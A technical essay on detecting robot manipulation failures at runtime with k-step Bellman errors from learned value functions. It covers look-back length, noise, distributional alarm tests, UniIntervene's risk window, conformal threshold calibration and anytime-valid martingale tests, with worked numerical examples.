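*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) studies the one-step version of this relation for state-action values. If two neighboring estimates are wrong in the same direction, their mistakes partly cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every correct value produces a Bellman error of only 0.01. Adding or subtracting 1 at random produces an average absolute Bellman error of 1, although every value is off by 1 in both cases.

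Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that a small Bellman error is poor evidence of an accurate value function. At the same discount, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error from about 0.5 to 100. They also trained networks on a million steps of a policy's own behavior in standard benchmarks. The networks trained to minimize the Bellman error directly had smaller Bellman errors but less accurate value estimates than those trained with an iterative method.

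This cancellation is partly useful for a runtime monitor. Without discounting, the k-step error is exactly right even if the network puts every state 10 steps too close to success. A proportional mistake cancels only partly. If the network predicts 48 steps when 60 remain and 32 when 40 remain, a healthy 20-step stretch has an error of 4 rather than 0. The most harmful mistake is an estimate that is too optimistic only after the failure, because Δ(sₜ) then cancels the true error.

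Small errors on successful rollouts therefore don't show that a monitor works. A network whose output rose by one per step would have no Bellman error on any rollout, including failed ones. An engineer also has to check that the value levels off or falls when something goes wrong.

### The monitoring loop

With a reward of −1 per step and no discount, Du and colleagues reduce the check to one inequality. The current strategy is suspect if

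V(sₜ₋ₖ) > V(sₜ) − k

For the slip in the running example, −60 > −58 − 20, so the condition holds. The paper's plots show the right side minus the left, which is the Bellman error with its sign reversed, so a mistake appears as a drop below zero.

The monitoring part of their printed algorithm works as follows:

1. Repeat the remaining steps until the task succeeds.
2. Sample several action chunks from the base policy and choose one, steering away from earlier failures.
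3. Execute the chosen chunk and observe the new state sₜ.
4. Add the rewards from the last k steps to V(sₜ) to get the target y.
5. Compare V(sₜ₋ₖ) with y.
6. If V(sₜ₋ₖ) is larger, return the robot to a neutral position and record a state to avoid.

Step 2 of the printed algorithm also uses k for the number of sampled chunks, which is unrelated to the number of look-back steps. In the experiments, the robot chose among 10 chunks in simulation and 3 on the real arm.

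As printed, step 4 discounts the rewards but omits the factor γᵏ that the k-step target requires on V(sₜ). This makes no difference when γ = 1, the setting that Du and colleagues recommend, but with a discounted value function the computed errors will be wrong.

As an example, a robot moves exactly on schedule from 60 to 40 steps before success, with γ = 0.99, k = 20 and a reward of −1 per step. The correct values at those two points are −45.3 and −33.1, and the discounted rewards between them add up to −18.2. The correct target is −18.2 + 0.818 × (−33.1) = −45.3, so the error is zero. The printed line gives a target of −51.3 and therefore an error of 6.0 on a perfect run.

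If the only reward is 1 at success, the omission hides failures instead. A robot that stalls 60 steps from success has a value of 0.55 at both ends of the window. The correct error is 0.55 − 0.818 × 0.55 = 0.10, but the printed line gives zero.

The check can't start until the program has saved k earlier estimates. The program should clear the saved estimates after every recovery. Otherwise, if the arm withdraws to a position 100 steps from success, the comparison with an old estimate of 60 gives an error of 60 and immediately triggers another alarm.

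As written, the loop executes a whole chunk between comparisons, so on Du and colleagues' real arm the check would run only every 0.8 seconds. To benefit from detection within a few frames, as in the plastic lime example, the program has to evaluate each new image and be able to interrupt a chunk.

### Testing the difference between two distributions

The inequality alone would raise far too many false alarms. When a robot progresses as an accurate value function predicts, the errors scatter around zero, so the inequality may hold in about half of the checks. At 20 checks per second, almost any rollout would soon trigger an alarm.

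Du and colleagues therefore ran a version that takes the network's uncertainty into account. Because the network outputs a distribution over levels of progress, the monitor has one distribution from k steps ago and another from now. It combines them into a distribution of the gain in progress. The probability of a gain d is the sum, over every earlier level p, of the probability that progress was p and is now p + d:

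P(gain = d) = Σₚ P_old(p) × P_new(p + d)

This operation is a convolution of the new distribution with a reversed copy of the old one. It treats the two estimates as independent, which gives the gain a simple mean and variance:

mean gain = μ_new − μ_old

variance of the gain = σ²_new + σ²_old

The monitor adds two standard deviations to the mean gain and raises an alarm only if the result is still below the expected progress. Du and colleagues chose this rule so that the robot would start over only when a mistake was quite certain. The rule uses only the mean and standard deviation, so a program can calculate both directly from the two network outputs and skip the convolution.

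In a 100-step task, a 20-step look-back requires a gain of 20 percentage points. Suppose that the network divides its probability equally among 38%, 40% and 42% as the gripper closes. Twenty steps later, after a slip, it gives a probability of 1/4 to 38%, 1/2 to 42% and 1/4 to 46%. Each pair of levels contributes the product of its probabilities:

| Gain in percentage points | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
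|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/12 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 2/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

A gain of 0, for example, can come from staying at 38% (1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12) or at 42% (1/3 × 1/2 = 2/12). The mean gain is 2 points and the variance is 10.7, so the standard deviation is about 3.27. The upper bound is 2 + 2 × 3.27 ≈ 8.5, well below 20, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Other estimates at the same moment lead to different decisions:

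| New estimate | Mean gain | Upper bound | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, spread over three levels as in training | 20 | 24.6 | No |
| 56%, with the same spread | 16 | 20.6 | No |
| Centered on 42% after a slip, as above | 2 | 8.5 | Yes |
| 90% probability of 42%, 10% probability of 70% | 4.8 | 21.9 | No |

The bare inequality would raise an alarm in the second row, where the robot is only slightly slow. The distributional test avoids that but misses the failure in the last row, although the network gives a 90% probability to almost no progress. The remaining 10% lies so far away that it raises the standard deviation to 8.6 points. Such uncertainty is likely after a slip, when the image may be unlike the training data. The check could instead add up the probabilities of all gains below 20 points and raise an alarm if the total is high. In the last row the total is 90%. This rule would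 use the full convolution but would need its own threshold.

Even a very confident network has some uncertainty, because its training targets cover three neighboring levels. If its outputs match those targets, two standard deviations of the gain come to 4.6 percentage points. In a 100-step task, the robot has to fall about 5 steps behind over the look-back window before the alarm sounds. In a 500-step task, the expected gain over 20 steps is only 4 points. A complete stall has a gain of zero and an upper bound of 4.6 points, which is above the expected gain, so it never triggers the alarm. The designer would have to lengthen the window or reduce the margin to detect it.

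The independence assumption can make the two-standard-deviation margin wider than necessary. The same network produces both estimates from images of the same scene, so its errors may be similar at both times. Similar errors would partly cancel in the difference, but the formula adds their variances. The margin is therefore a rule of thumb, and its actual false-alarm rate has to be measured on real rollouts.

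### The same quantity as a training label

Amin and colleagues use the k-step Bellman error, with its sign reversed, to label the recorded actions that train π∗0.6. During training on a specific task, they compare the value estimate at each action with the estimate 50 steps later. Their robots run at 50 steps per second, so the window lasts one second, as it does in Bellman-Guided Retrials. The label for an action at step t uses the same two estimates that a monitor would compare at step t + 50.

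The training method turns each advantage into a short text input, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and the policy learns to produce the recorded actions given that label. The method labels human corrections positive whatever their estimated advantage. When the robot later works on its own, it always receives the positive label. Amin and colleagues show that the labels can mark recognizable mistakes, as in one laundry recording where the advantage is negative when the left arm swings up and crumples a folded shirt.

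However, a monitor that used the same cutoffs as the training labels would raise alarms during most of the robot's ordinary work. During task-specific training, Amin and colleagues generally set the cutoff so that about 40% of the data from the policy's rollouts counts as positive. They lowered the share to about 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was reliable but slow. Training can tolerate some wrong labels because it draws on hundreds of rollouts, whereas a monitor may interrupt the robot because of a single comparison.

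In the earlier, general training phase, Amin and colleagues use the outcome of the whole recording instead of a value 50 steps later. This requires only one value estimate per label, but the result is noisier, and a monitor could not calculate it until the rollout ended. The finished policy runs without the value function, so a robot trained this way has no runtime check unless an engineer adds one.

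## Choosing how many steps to look back

The look-back k determines how much progress the robot should make between the monitor's two value estimates. If k is too small, the expected progress is less than the uncertainty in the estimates, and even a robot that has stopped moving won't trigger an alarm. If k is too large, an ordinary difference in speed between the robot and its demonstrators adds up until it looks like a failure. Du and colleagues tuned k only lightly and generally had success with 20 steps, or one second. A good k depends on the length of the task, the accuracy of the value function and the pace of the policy.

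### Bias and the discount

Du and colleagues justify the k-step target partly by its lower bias. Bias here is the average difference between the target and the true value of the older state. The rewards in the target are observed, so the bias comes entirely from the value estimate at the end, which the target multiplies by γᵏ. This leads to a standard result in reinforcement learning, the error-reduction property:

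max |E[k-step target] − V_true| ≤ γᵏ × max |V − V_true|

Both maxima are over all states, and V_true is the correct value function for the policy. With γ = 0.99, the factor γᵏ is 0.82 for a look-back of 20 steps and 0.37 for 100 steps.

A longer target also contains more of the randomness of the rollout. Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, prove a bound that includes both effects. They consider a learner that updates its value estimates from n rollouts per state. If the worst error before the update is Δ_old, then with probability at least 1 − δ the worst error afterwards satisfies

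Δ_new ≤ [(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)] × √(3 log(k/δ) / n) + γᵏ Δ_old

The first term allows for chance variation in the rewards and grows with k. The second is the error left over from the old estimates, which shrinks as k increases. In a small simulation, Kearns and Singh found that large values of k reduced the error quickly at first but left a larger error in the end.

The bias argument fails for the version of the check that Du and colleagues recommend, because that version sets γ = 1, which makes the factor 1 for every k. Daley, White and Machado note in *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that all multi-step targets have the same factor when γ = 1. The target could still be more accurate if states near success are easier to judge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

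A longer undiscounted look-back helps because the expected progress grows with the window, while an error in the newest estimate stays the same size. An error of ten steps is twice the expected progress over a 5-step window, but a fifth of that over a 50-step window.

Adding a discount to reduce the bias would barely help the monitor, because discounting also reduces the error that a real failure produces. For a robot that stalls 60 steps from success, with k = 20, a discount of 0.99 cuts the Bellman error from 20 to 10. If each estimate of the steps left has an independent standard deviation of one step, the error from the stall is 14.1 times the combined standard deviation with or without the discount.

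### Two sources of noise

Because only the two end estimates matter, noise in the value estimates doesn't accumulate over the window. Variation in the robot's pace does accumulate. Daley and colleagues model this kind of growth by giving every one-step error the same variance κ and every pair of errors the same correlation ρ. Without discounting, the variance over k steps is

(1 − ρ)kκ + ρk²κ

For example, suppose a single step has a standard deviation of 0.5, so κ = 0.25. If the steps are independent, the standard deviation is 2.2 over 20 steps and 4.5 over 80. The error from a complete stall grows from 20 to 80, so the longer window separates the stall from normal variation more clearly. If the steps are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation grows from 10 to 40 and the longer window has no advantage. A robot that is slow throughout one rollout and quick throughout another is closer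 to the correlated case.

The model assumes that ρ is zero or positive, so it doesn't describe noise in the value estimates, where one bad estimate raises one error and lowers the next. A monitor has to allow for both. If each estimate has variance σ² and its noise is independent of the pace, the total is

variance of the k-step error = 2σ² + (1 − ρ)kκ + ρk²κ

Increasing k improves the separation at short look-backs, where estimation noise dominates, but stops helping once the look-back is long enough for persistent differences in pace to dominate.

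### An illustrative 150-step task

For example, if a value function divides a 150-step task into 50 bins, each bin covers three steps. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 2 bins, the two-standard-deviation rule requires a margin of 2 × √(2² + 2²) = 5.66 bins, or about 17 steps. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot has lost more than this over the window.

A robot working at a fraction p of the expected pace loses (1 − p)k steps, so k has to be at least about 17/(1 − p):

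| Robot's pace | Steps lost over the window | Smallest k that triggers an alarm | Time at 20 steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stall | k | 17 | 0.85 seconds |
| Half the expected pace | k/2 | 34 | 1.7 seconds |
| 80% of the expected pace | k/5 | 85 | 4.25 seconds |

These are averages, and noise will make individual alarms earlier or later. The last row is a false alarm if the policy is healthy but slower than its demonstrators. The designer needs a look-back between 34 and 84 steps to catch a robot at half pace without stopping a healthy one at 80% pace.

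With the usual look-back of 20 steps, the monitor catches a complete stall but misses any robot moving at more than about 15% of the expected pace. If the value function is more certain, with outputs as narrow as the three-bin training targets, the margin is only 7 steps, and the same look-back catches any pace below about 65%. However, false alarms for the policy at 80% pace then start at a look-back of 35 steps.

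Increasing k beyond 17 doesn't delay the alarm for a stall that follows normal progress. The robot falls one step further behind schedule with each step it stalls, so the alarm comes after about 17 steps whether k is 20 or 80. A long window does delay the alarm if the robot was ahead of schedule, because the window still includes that earlier gain. A robot that gained 10 steps just before it stalled would trigger the alarm after about 27 steps. Look-backs shorter than 17 steps can't detect a stall, but they can detect a large fall in value. Even with k = 5, a sudden setback of 20 steps exceeds the margin immediately.

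The margin in steps grows with task length, so detecting a stall in a 500-step task with the same bins and uncertainty requires k to be at least 57.

Running the monitor only between action chunks can delay the alarm further. With 16-step chunks, a stall that begins just after a check will go undetected at the next check, 16 steps later, and trigger an alarm only at 32 steps. With k = 85, the monitor also cannot make its first comparison until step 85, which leaves more than half of a 150-step task unmonitored. A simple solution is to compare each new estimate with the first one until the window fills, using the number of elapsed steps as the look-back.

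Subtracting the policy's average error on successful rollouts makes long look-backs safer, but it also makes failures harder to detect. For a policy that runs at 80% of the demonstrators' pace, a complete stall then adds only 0.8 to the error per step, so a 20-step look-back would miss it. The smallest useful k rises to 22 for a stall and 57 for a slowdown to half the demonstrators' pace.

### When the current state is unfamiliar

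Du and colleagues' other reason for a longer look-back is that the older estimate probably comes from a familiar state. This is true soon after a failure, but the error also depends on the new estimate.

In the 150-step task, let an object slip out of the gripper 60 steps from success, after which the robot makes no progress. With k = 20 and a fixed margin of 17 steps, the result depends on how the network responds to the unfamiliar images:

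| Value estimate after the slip | Error m steps after the slip, within the window | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 15 steps, then stays flat | m + 15 | After 2 steps |
| Stays flat | m | After 17 steps |
| Rises by 1 per step | 0 | Never |
| Jumps up by 30 steps, then stays flat | m − 30 | After about 20 steps |

*Robometer* (2026), which presents a general reward model for robots, includes examples of the first two patterns. The model's predicted progress falls sharply after a robot drops or spills something, and levels off or oscillates when a robot gets stuck. The third pattern is the dangerous one, and value models can produce it. In an example from *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), the predicted value rises again after a failed recovery. No choice of k would reveal the failure, because the false progress matches the expected progress.

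The last row shows a disadvantage of comparing with a familiar state. While the older estimate is from before the slip, the false jump hides the stall. After 20 steps, both estimates come from unfamiliar states and contain the same mistake. The mistake cancels, so the error rises to 20 and triggers an alarm. With k = 60, the older estimate would still be from before the slip at that point, and the alarm would come only after 47 steps.

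A longer look-back is better if the value falls when the object slips and then starts rising at the normal rate, perhaps because the empty gripper continues the usual motion. The fall adds to the error only while the older estimate dates from before the slip. With k = 20, that period lasts one second, so a monitor that checks only every 0.8 seconds may check just once during it. Once both estimates come from unfamiliar states, the check measures only whether the network's output is still rising, regardless of its level.

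In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. The predictions tended to move toward a constant, often close to the best single prediction one could make without seeing the input. The researchers attribute this to the weaker internal signals that unfamiliar inputs produce, which make the output depend mostly on the network's fixed bias terms. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and did not test value functions.

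If this pattern holds for the network in Bellman-Guided Retrials, the constant would be a nearly even distribution over all 50 bins, because the training frames come from every stage of the task. The average of that distribution is 50% progress, so the estimate would rise after a failure in the first half of the task and fall after one in the second half.

The wide spread would cause a more serious problem. An even distribution over 50 bins has a standard deviation of 14.4 bins, so the two-standard-deviation margin would grow from 17 steps to about 87. With k = 20, the monitor would raise an alarm only for failures in about the last 5% of the task. If both estimates had reverted to the constant, the margin would be 122 steps. Du and colleagues did detect slips on a real robot, so their network evidently didn't revert this far in those cases. A sudden widening of the output distribution could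 still serve as a separate warning.

Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training objective so that the constant leads to cautious behavior. In one of their tests, a classifier that could abstain was trained to predict the reward of each choice, and it abstained more often as the images became noisier. When a value function is trained only on successes, its progress labels average about 0.5. Adding an equal number of frames from failures, labeled 0, would lower the average to about 0.25, so the value would fall after more of the possible failures.

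### Combining several look-backs

A monitor can use several look-backs instead of one. Daley and colleagues prove that a weighted average of multi-step targets has lower variance than a single target with the same average length, unless the one-step errors are perfectly correlated. They study learning targets, which look forward from a shared starting state, but the same variance calculation applies to a monitor that looks backward from a shared present state.

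Averaging the errors from look-backs of 10 and 30 steps, for example, gives full weight to the last 10 one-step errors and half weight to the 20 before them. If the variations in pace are independent, they contribute a variance of 15κ, compared with 20κ for a single 20-step look-back. The variance from estimation noise falls from 2σ² to 1.5σ². In the 150-step task, this reduces the margin for estimation noise from 17 steps to 14.7, so the monitor detects a steady pace below 26% of normal instead of below 15%. However, it takes about 20 steps instead of 17 to flag a complete stall.

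*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses a trained logistic model to weight windows of different lengths. Its method monitors interpretable features inside the policy, such as whether the policy represents a bowl as grasped, and averages each one over a short, a middle and a long window. The logistic model combines these averages with other measurements into one alarm score. The alarm sounds only after the score has stayed high for a fixed number of frames, which filters out single noisy frames but adds more delay.

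Expected progress can also depend on the stage of the task. *Reflex* (2026) describes a system that saves time by reusing past robot actions and calls the policy again when the robot stagnates. For the current window, it finds the most similar window in every successful recorded episode and derives its limits from those matches. This would suit tasks with slow stages, such as aligning a part, where a fixed expected pace could cause false alarms. Each false alarm triggers an extra policy call, so the designers would rather miss a mild slowdown than raise a false alarm.

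### UniIntervene's discounted window

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a short, weighted window during training on a real robot arm. The robot improves by reinforcement learning, and a person normally takes over when it gets stuck. UniIntervene uses the value estimates to detect many of these cases and moves the robot to a more promising state without human help.

Its values run from 0 at the start to 1 at success. If ΔVₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁ is the latest gain and ε is the expected gain per step, the risk is

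Rₜ = (1 − Vₜ) × [(ε − ΔVₜ) + γᵣ(ε − ΔVₜ₋₁) + … + γᵣᴷ⁻¹(ε − ΔVₜ₋ₖ₊₁)]

The window has K = 8 steps (written k in the last subscript), the expected gain is ε = 0.005, and γᵣ = 0.9 reduces the weight of older steps. The formula doesn't clip the shortfalls at zero, so a fast step can offset a slow one. With clipping, only the dips would count, so estimates that fluctuated around steady progress would build up risk.

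If γᵣ = 1, the estimates in between cancel:

Rₜ = (1 − Vₜ) × (Vₜ₋ₖ + Kε − Vₜ)

The second factor is the k-step Bellman error for a reward of −ε per step, so the risk is this error multiplied by the remaining progress.

With γᵣ = 0.9, the calculation amounts to comparing the newest value with a weighted average of the previous eight. The oldest has a weight of 0.48 and the others have weights between 0.05 and 0.10, so the average look-back is 5.7 steps. If the noise in the estimates is independent, the variance of the difference is 1.27σ², down from 2σ² for a plain 8-step comparison, but the expected progress also falls from 8ε to 5.7ε. The stall is then slightly harder to separate from the noise.

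A learned component predicts Rₜ from the recent values and a forecast of the next image's features. The system converts the prediction to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function and intervenes at 0.5, which corresponds to a predicted risk of zero. The remaining progress, 1 − Vₜ, is positive until success, so this factor can't change the sign of the risk and wouldn't affect when the system intervenes if the predictions were exact.

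The rule's only tolerance for noise comes from its low expected gain per step, a rate at which a task would take 200 steps to complete. Two successful episodes that Deng and colleagues illustrate took 42 and 95 steps, so they gained about 0.024 and 0.011 per step on average. The robot would have to slow to about a fifth of its average pace in the first episode, or half in the second, before the risk became positive. This tolerance grows in proportion to the window, so a longer window would not by itself cause false alarms for a steady policy that is somewhat slow.

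The paper's formula derives the intervention score from the predicted risk, but the appendix also describes a separate trigger component trained on yes-or-no labels. The paper doesn't explain how the two combine, so anyone reproducing the system would have to decide.

The value function trains on both successes and failures. Its progress labels rise evenly from 0 to 1 in successful episodes and stay at 0 in failed ones. The training objective combines these labels with temporal-difference learning, a penalty for any fall in value during a success, and a small term that discourages high values in unsupported states. On held-out insertion episodes, the average value was 0.53 for successes and 0.09 for failures. For picking up an eggplant, the averages were 0.53 and 0.24. These averages cover whole episodes, so they don't measure how soon the value reacts to a mistake. The penalty for falling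 values could also make the network less sensitive to fumbles that the robot corrects before succeeding.

When the system intervenes, it searches a memory of earlier episodes for a situation like the current one and retrieves a higher-value state that the robot reached afterwards. A recovery policy then produces eight actions to move the robot toward that state.

Deng and colleagues tested the system on five tasks and evaluated each trained policy in 20 episodes per task. The main baseline, HiL-SERL, combines reinforcement learning with human corrections. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the share of training steps under human control:

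| Task | HiL-SERL | HiL-SERL with UniIntervene |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up an eggplant | 90%, 28.7% | 95%, 10.0% |
| Inserting a flexible tube | 60%, 30.2% | 70%, 15.8% |
| Inserting a memory module | 85%, 32.3% | 95%, 12.1% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 85%, 30.5% | 90%, 10.9% |
| Folding a towel | 85%, 49.8% | 90%, 24.1% |
| Average | 81%, 34.3% | 88%, 14.6% |

The paper's reported 8.6% improvement in success is relative. The absolute gain is 7 percentage points, or one or two more successful episodes per task, which is weak evidence that the final policy is better. Human control fell by more, and it fell in every task, with rates measured over three training runs. Some of this reduction may be due to a different division of work, since the procedure with UniIntervene reserves human takeovers for unsafe or unfamiliar situations.

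Another baseline, which added a failure predictor and a recovery policy to HiL-SERL, reached 77% success with 24.6% human control. Its predictor also received the last eight values, along with camera images, so a value history alone doesn't explain UniIntervene's better results.

Deng and colleagues tested the risk window directly by removing it on the eggplant and memory-module tasks. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.882 to 0.832. Success fell from 95% to 85%, and human control rose from 11.1% to 16.9%. Removing the memory of recovery targets caused the same drop in success and a similar rise in human control, to 16.1%, without changing the F1 score.

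The F1 score measures agreement with automatic labels, which a program assigns by applying rules for declines, plateaus and sudden drops to the value sequence. The labeling program also uses an 8-step window, so a model without a window would probably match the labels less well, even if it recognized real failures just as well.

Deng and colleagues also point to the timing of the interventions in the two illustrated episodes, at step 13 for the memory module and step 8 for the towel. They interpret this as the system waiting until a stagnation has reached its lowest point. But if the count starts at zero, step 8 is the first step with eight changes in value available, so the towel example is weak evidence that the system waits for the lowest point. The experiment without the window supports using recent history, but it doesn't compare eight steps with any other length.

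## Setting the alarm threshold

With the two-standard-deviation margin that Du and colleagues use, a healthy robot triggers an alarm in 2.3% of checks if the errors follow a normal distribution. But the network estimates that standard deviation itself, and its estimate may not match how much the error varies over good rollouts. If the true standard deviation is twice the estimate, the margin is only one true standard deviation, and a healthy robot triggers an alarm in 16% of checks. If it is half the estimate, false alarms almost disappear, but so do alarms for moderate failures.

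### The cost of repeated testing

Even with an accurate standard deviation, 2.3% is the false-alarm rate of a single check. A 200-step rollout contains ten separate 20-step windows. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.977¹⁰ ≈ 0.21

With ten comparisons per rollout, the monitor would interrupt about 21% of good rollouts. In a 500-step task, with 25 windows, it would interrupt about 44%. Running the monitor at every step of the shorter task would add 171 overlapping comparisons to the original ten, so its rate would be at least as high.

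Under the same assumptions, a 5% rate over ten windows requires 0.5% per window, or a margin of 2.57 standard deviations. That figure depends on the extreme tail of the normal distribution, so a few badly lit images can make it wrong.

This effect appears in the results of *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025), which tested several kinds of threshold on scores for unfamiliar images and uncertain actions. A threshold that treated each timestep separately caught 91% of failures but raised false alarms in 35% of successful rollouts. A constant threshold based on the highest score in each rollout reduced false alarms to 13%, but it caught 59% of failures.

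### Calibrating on successful rollouts

Conformal prediction avoids both problems by treating the whole rollout as the unit and measuring the errors directly. The procedure for a k-step monitor is as follows:

1. Fix the policy, the value function, the look-back k and the timing of the checks.
2. Run the policy under the conditions in which it will work, with the monitor recording but not interrupting.
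3. Keep the n rollouts that succeed.
4. Record the largest k-step Bellman error in each one.
5. Sort these n numbers and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest. Here α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
6. In later rollouts, raise an alarm when the error exceeds that number.

If a new successful rollout is exchangeable with the n earlier ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most α. An alarm at any step means that the largest error exceeded the threshold, so the bound covers every check in the rollout.

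Suppose 20 successful rollouts have these largest errors, in steps:

3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 19

| Acceptable false-alarm rate | Position in the ranking | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17th | 11 |
| 10% | 19th | 14 |
| 5% | 20th | 19 |
| 1% | 21st | None |

At 5%, the position is 21 × 0.95 = 19.95, which rounds up to 20, so the threshold is the largest error seen. At 1%, the position is 21 × 0.99 = 20.79, which rounds up to 21, but there are only 20 errors. A finite threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 successes, which is 19 for a 5% rate and 99 for a 1% rate.

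With so few rollouts, a single one can determine the threshold. Here, one robot's pause of about a second raised it from 14 to 19. If the robot had also slipped back slightly during that pause, the threshold could have exceeded 20, and with k = 20 a complete stall would never have triggered an alarm. The designer should check that the threshold is well below k. If it isn't, the designer should use a longer look-back or accept a higher false-alarm rate, then recalibrate on fresh rollouts.

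The 5% is also an average over all possible sets of 20 rollouts. For any particular set, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 99 successes and the same 5% target, that chance falls to about 2.5%. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5%, the threshold can be set to the largest error from 59 successes, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

The procedure works for any score, so a designer can keep the network's estimate of its own uncertainty. Du and colleagues' rule is equivalent to an alarm when

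(expected gain − mean gain) / standard deviation of the gain > 2

Calibrating this ratio replaces the 2 with a number measured on the robot. Calibration also accounts for a policy that is slower than its demonstrators, because the slower pace raises the errors in the calibration rollouts too. Subtracting the policy's average error first would not affect when the alarm fires, because it would lower the errors and the threshold by the same amount.

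A rollout still counts as a success if the robot drops the object but then retrieves it and finishes the task. Its large error belongs in the calibration set if an alarm during such a recovery would be unwelcome. Designers who would rather interrupt fumbles can leave these rollouts out, but the bound then covers only successes without fumbles.

### Thresholds that vary during the task

A constant threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms during the most irregular stage of the task. Suppose the error rarely exceeds 5 while the arm reaches for a peg but often approaches 18 while it aligns the peg with a hole. A threshold near 18 would miss most problems during the reach.

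A time-varying band gives each stage its own limit. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, split the successful rollouts into two groups. The first group supplies the average score μ(t) at each step and a scale s(t) for its normal variation. For each rollout in the second group, a program finds the largest value of

(score at step t − μ(t)) / s(t)

The upper limit is μ(t) + h × s(t), where h is the conformal quantile of these values. Because h again comes from whole rollouts, the band controls the false-alarm rate over the entire attempt. The formula in Xu and colleagues' appendix subtracts in the opposite order, which would measure drops below the average, so an upper limit requires reversing the subtraction.

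Only the second group counts toward the minimum number of successes. Splitting 20 rollouts evenly leaves 10 for the quantile, and the lowest false-alarm rate they can support is 1/11, or about 9%. When Xu and colleagues had a real robot wipe up a spill with a towel of a new color, they had just 4 successes for the average and 10 for the width.

In Römer and colleagues' tests, the band caught 72% of failures, compared with 59% for the constant threshold, but false alarms rose from 13% to 16%. Xu and colleagues also added a band to an existing detector, STAC, which checks for inconsistency between successive action predictions. Accuracy or detection time improved in 13 of 16 comparisons. In one task that normally takes about 151 steps, the average detection time fell from 352 steps to 119. But STAC adds up its score over the rollout, so a constant threshold high enough for the end of the task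 is far too high at the start. A k-step error doesn't accumulate this way and would probably gain less from a band.

A band indexed by elapsed time also relies on every rollout reaching each stage at about the same time. A robot that starts the alignment late may be held to the strict limit meant for another stage. With a value function, the designer could index the band by estimated progress instead. The estimate from k steps ago is a safer index than the current one, since it probably predates any failure.

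### What the bound covers

Calibration guarantees that the monitor interrupts, on average, at most a fraction α of successful rollouts, if they come from the same conditions as the calibration rollouts. It does not limit missed failures, since an infinitely high threshold would satisfy the guarantee without ever raising an alarm. If the value estimate keeps rising after an object slips, calibration cannot help the monitor detect the failure.

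The bound also no longer holds when the conditions change. Römer and colleagues measured average rates of 13% and 16%, well above the 5.5% average of their targets, which ranged from 1% to 10%. Most of their test rollouts had altered objects or positions. They also reused the calibration rollouts to train one of the detectors, which the proof doesn't allow.

Xu and colleagues found a larger effect on real robots. When they changed the towel's color, or crumpled it and put a spatula beside it, thresholds from the original scene sometimes flagged every rollout, including the successes. Many of those successes were slow or jerky, which raised their scores. But in simulation, the original thresholds still worked well after the researchers moved a camera by 10 cm. The effect of a given change is hard to predict, so the practical way to measure it is to run a few test rollouts.

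A retry also changes the conditions. The arm starts from a different position, the object may have moved, and the policy is steering away from its last attempt. Retries are more common in difficult scenes, too. In the earlier example, one handle in ten was slippery, but after one slip the probability that the handle was slippery was 50%. The calibration set for a retry threshold therefore needs to include successful retries.

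### Bellman errors as a fair bet

Conformal calibration treats the value function as a black box, while a second approach uses the Bellman equation. With a reward of −1 per step, t − V(sₜ) is a forecast of the task's total length, the steps already taken plus the estimated steps left. In the slipping example, the forecast is 40 + 60 = 100 as the gripper closes and 60 + 58 = 118 twenty steps later. The k-step Bellman error is the change in this forecast, which here is 18.

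A correct forecast of a rollout's length has no predictable drift, which makes it a martingale. The same is true of the success forecast that Francis-Meretzki and colleagues identify with the value function. *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space* (2021) builds methods for training value functions on this idea. When the value function learns only from successful rollouts, the property holds among successful rollouts, provided the training rollouts came from the policy now running.

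This permits a test that remains valid however often the monitor checks. Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets at every step that the next one-step error, eₜ, will be positive:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜeₜ)

The gambler chooses the stake λₜ before seeing the error and keeps it small enough that the capital can't become negative. If the errors have no drift, the bet is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the alarm sounds when the capital reaches 20. *Anytime-valid sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales* (2022) gives the general form of such tests, which also allow errors that are negative on average.

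No published monitor appears to apply this test to a value function's Bellman errors. The closest work is *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A barrier certificate is a function that should not rise on average while a system behaves safely. The paper's monitor bets on increases in a learned certificate, raising its stake after recent increases and resetting its capital for every episode. In a test with a VLA, the monitor and a preset intervention reduced unsafe rollouts and added 0.43 milliseconds per step.

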